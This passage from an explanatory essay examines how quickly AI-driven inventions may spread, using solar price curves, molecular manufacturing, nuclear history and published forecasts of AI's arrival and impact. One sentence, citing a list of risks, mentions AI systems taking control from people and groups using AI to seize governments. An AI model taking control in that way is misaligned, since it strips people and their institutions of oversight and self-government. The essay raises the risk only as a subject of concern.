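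| Molecular manufacturing | A first working machine, then the industry to copy it | Only in living cells, for certain molecules |

Software comes closest to the immediate change enthusiasts imagine, because it needs no factory. People may still take years to reorganise their work to make use of it, as they did with electric motors.

The medicines that are easiest to test would probably come first. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* argues that if AI produces better drug candidates while trials stay slow, investors will favour diseases such as cancer, where a trial can show a clear result fairly soon, and treatments for ageing will fall behind.

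Solar power shows what can happen when the basic invention already works but costs too much. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the price of solar panels per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. The price fell about 27% each time capacity doubled. They use a more cautious 20% per doubling for humanoid robots, and estimate that making 100,000 times as many as the world has made so far would cut the price by about 97.5%. Much of such improvement comes from making the product, finding out what goes wrong and making it again. An agent could learn more from each round, and simulations could replace some rounds, but the half-century fall in solar prices didn't depend on one clever idea.

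Molecular manufacturing is far more speculative. The proposed machines would build objects by guiding individual reactive molecules into place with atomic precision. The ideal version could print almost any stable structure, including computer chips and medicines. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that cells already contain molecular machines that assemble proteins from genetic instructions, so some manufacturing of this kind is clearly possible. But a cell makes a limited range of molecules in a watery solution full of suitable ingredients, which doesn't show that anyone could build a printer for nearly everything. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect nanotechnology to come late in a technology explosion.

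They also use biology to suggest how fast industry might eventually grow. Fruit flies can double their combined weight in less than a week under ideal conditions, which shows that physics allows complex things to multiply quickly. They don't claim that factories would match this, since factories have to respect property rights and wait for planning permission. Factories also need steel, chips and electricity from other factories, whereas flies find their food ready-made.

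Binder's yearly doubling falls between these speculations and the record of solar power, because its components are familiar but nobody has built an economy that runs without human workers. Forecasters who combine all three kinds of evidence need to state which steps in their forecast people have already carried out.

### Why harm can arrive first

Harmful inventions may take effect sooner than beneficial ones because they may need only one determined user, who will not ask for approval. A new vaccine, for example, does the most good when millions of people can get it and trust it. Nuclear physics also produced a weapon first. Scientists discovered fission in December 1938, and the United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945. The first nuclear power station to supply a public grid opened nearly nine years later, in the Soviet Union in 1954. The bomb had a single customer with a vast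 budget and didn't have to compete with coal on price.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists dangers that a century of progress in a decade could bring in quick succession, including new weapons, AI systems that take control from people, and small groups that use AI to take over a government. Many of these could come about without wide adoption. A ruler who wanted an obedient automated police force would need factories and software, but not the agreement of the people it policed. Software for mass persuasion needs even less, because its makers can distribute it immediately and the public doesn't have to buy it.

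Like other benefits, protection can be slow to arrive because someone has to pay for it and install it. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend stockpiling protective equipment, installing germ-killing ultraviolet lamps indoors and watching for new diseases. The lamps have to be fitted room by room, and an attacker can look for a building without any. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar point about drone swarms, which currently cost much less to build and operate than to defend against.

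Some harms come later, though. A huge nuclear arsenal takes a huge industry to build, and some damage appears only when a useful technology has spread very widely. If fusion plants produced half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth, their heat alone would warm the planet by about 25°C, but people would have a long time to notice the problem developing.

Forecasts of harm can also be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in September 2025 that AI had not manipulated elections in the way many people had predicted, but that companion chatbots had caused harms that surprised most observers. They argue that safeguards outside the technology work. Doctors, for instance, can be sued for malpractice, and most don't let a chatbot decide how to treat a patient. Such safeguards restrain people who have something to lose by breaking the rules, but they do less to stop someone who already intends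 harm.

People might also have too little time to respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century happening ten times faster, so that the 13 days of the Cuban Missile Crisis shrink to 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. MacAskill and Moorhouse also compare the speed-up to technology advancing at its normal pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. AI advisers could help leaders understand their choices faster, but parliaments would still need time to debate, and both sides of a treaty would still need to trust it.

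### What forecasters expect

Many well-known forecasts are about when a certain kind of AI will arrive, not when it will change how people live. The forecasting site Metaculus asks "When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" To count, a system has to pass a set of mental and robotic tests, including a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person. The community's median forecast was mid-2030 in February 2025 and had moved later, to October 2032, by 26 July 2026. Jack Clark forecasts that AI research will probably need no people by the end of 2028. Even if correct, either forecast would give only the starting date for the delays described above.

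In a 2022 survey, AI Impacts asked AI researchers to suppose that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It then asked how likely it was that the rate of global technological improvement would increase dramatically as a result, for example tenfold. The median answer was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty years. Most respondents evidently thought that such an acceleration was likely eventually, but that it would probably take more than two years. The survey is now old, and people who build AI are not necessarily good judges of factories or drug trials.

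Forecasts of wider change differ even more. Crawford thinks AI will probably take decades to transform most sectors of the economy, because people still have to fit it to each new use. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that the world would be pretty much the same in 2027. They decline to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think the outcome depends on political choices not yet made. MacAskill and Moorhouse still expect a century's worth of progress in a decade, though they accept that a fixed lag of a few years could delay its start.
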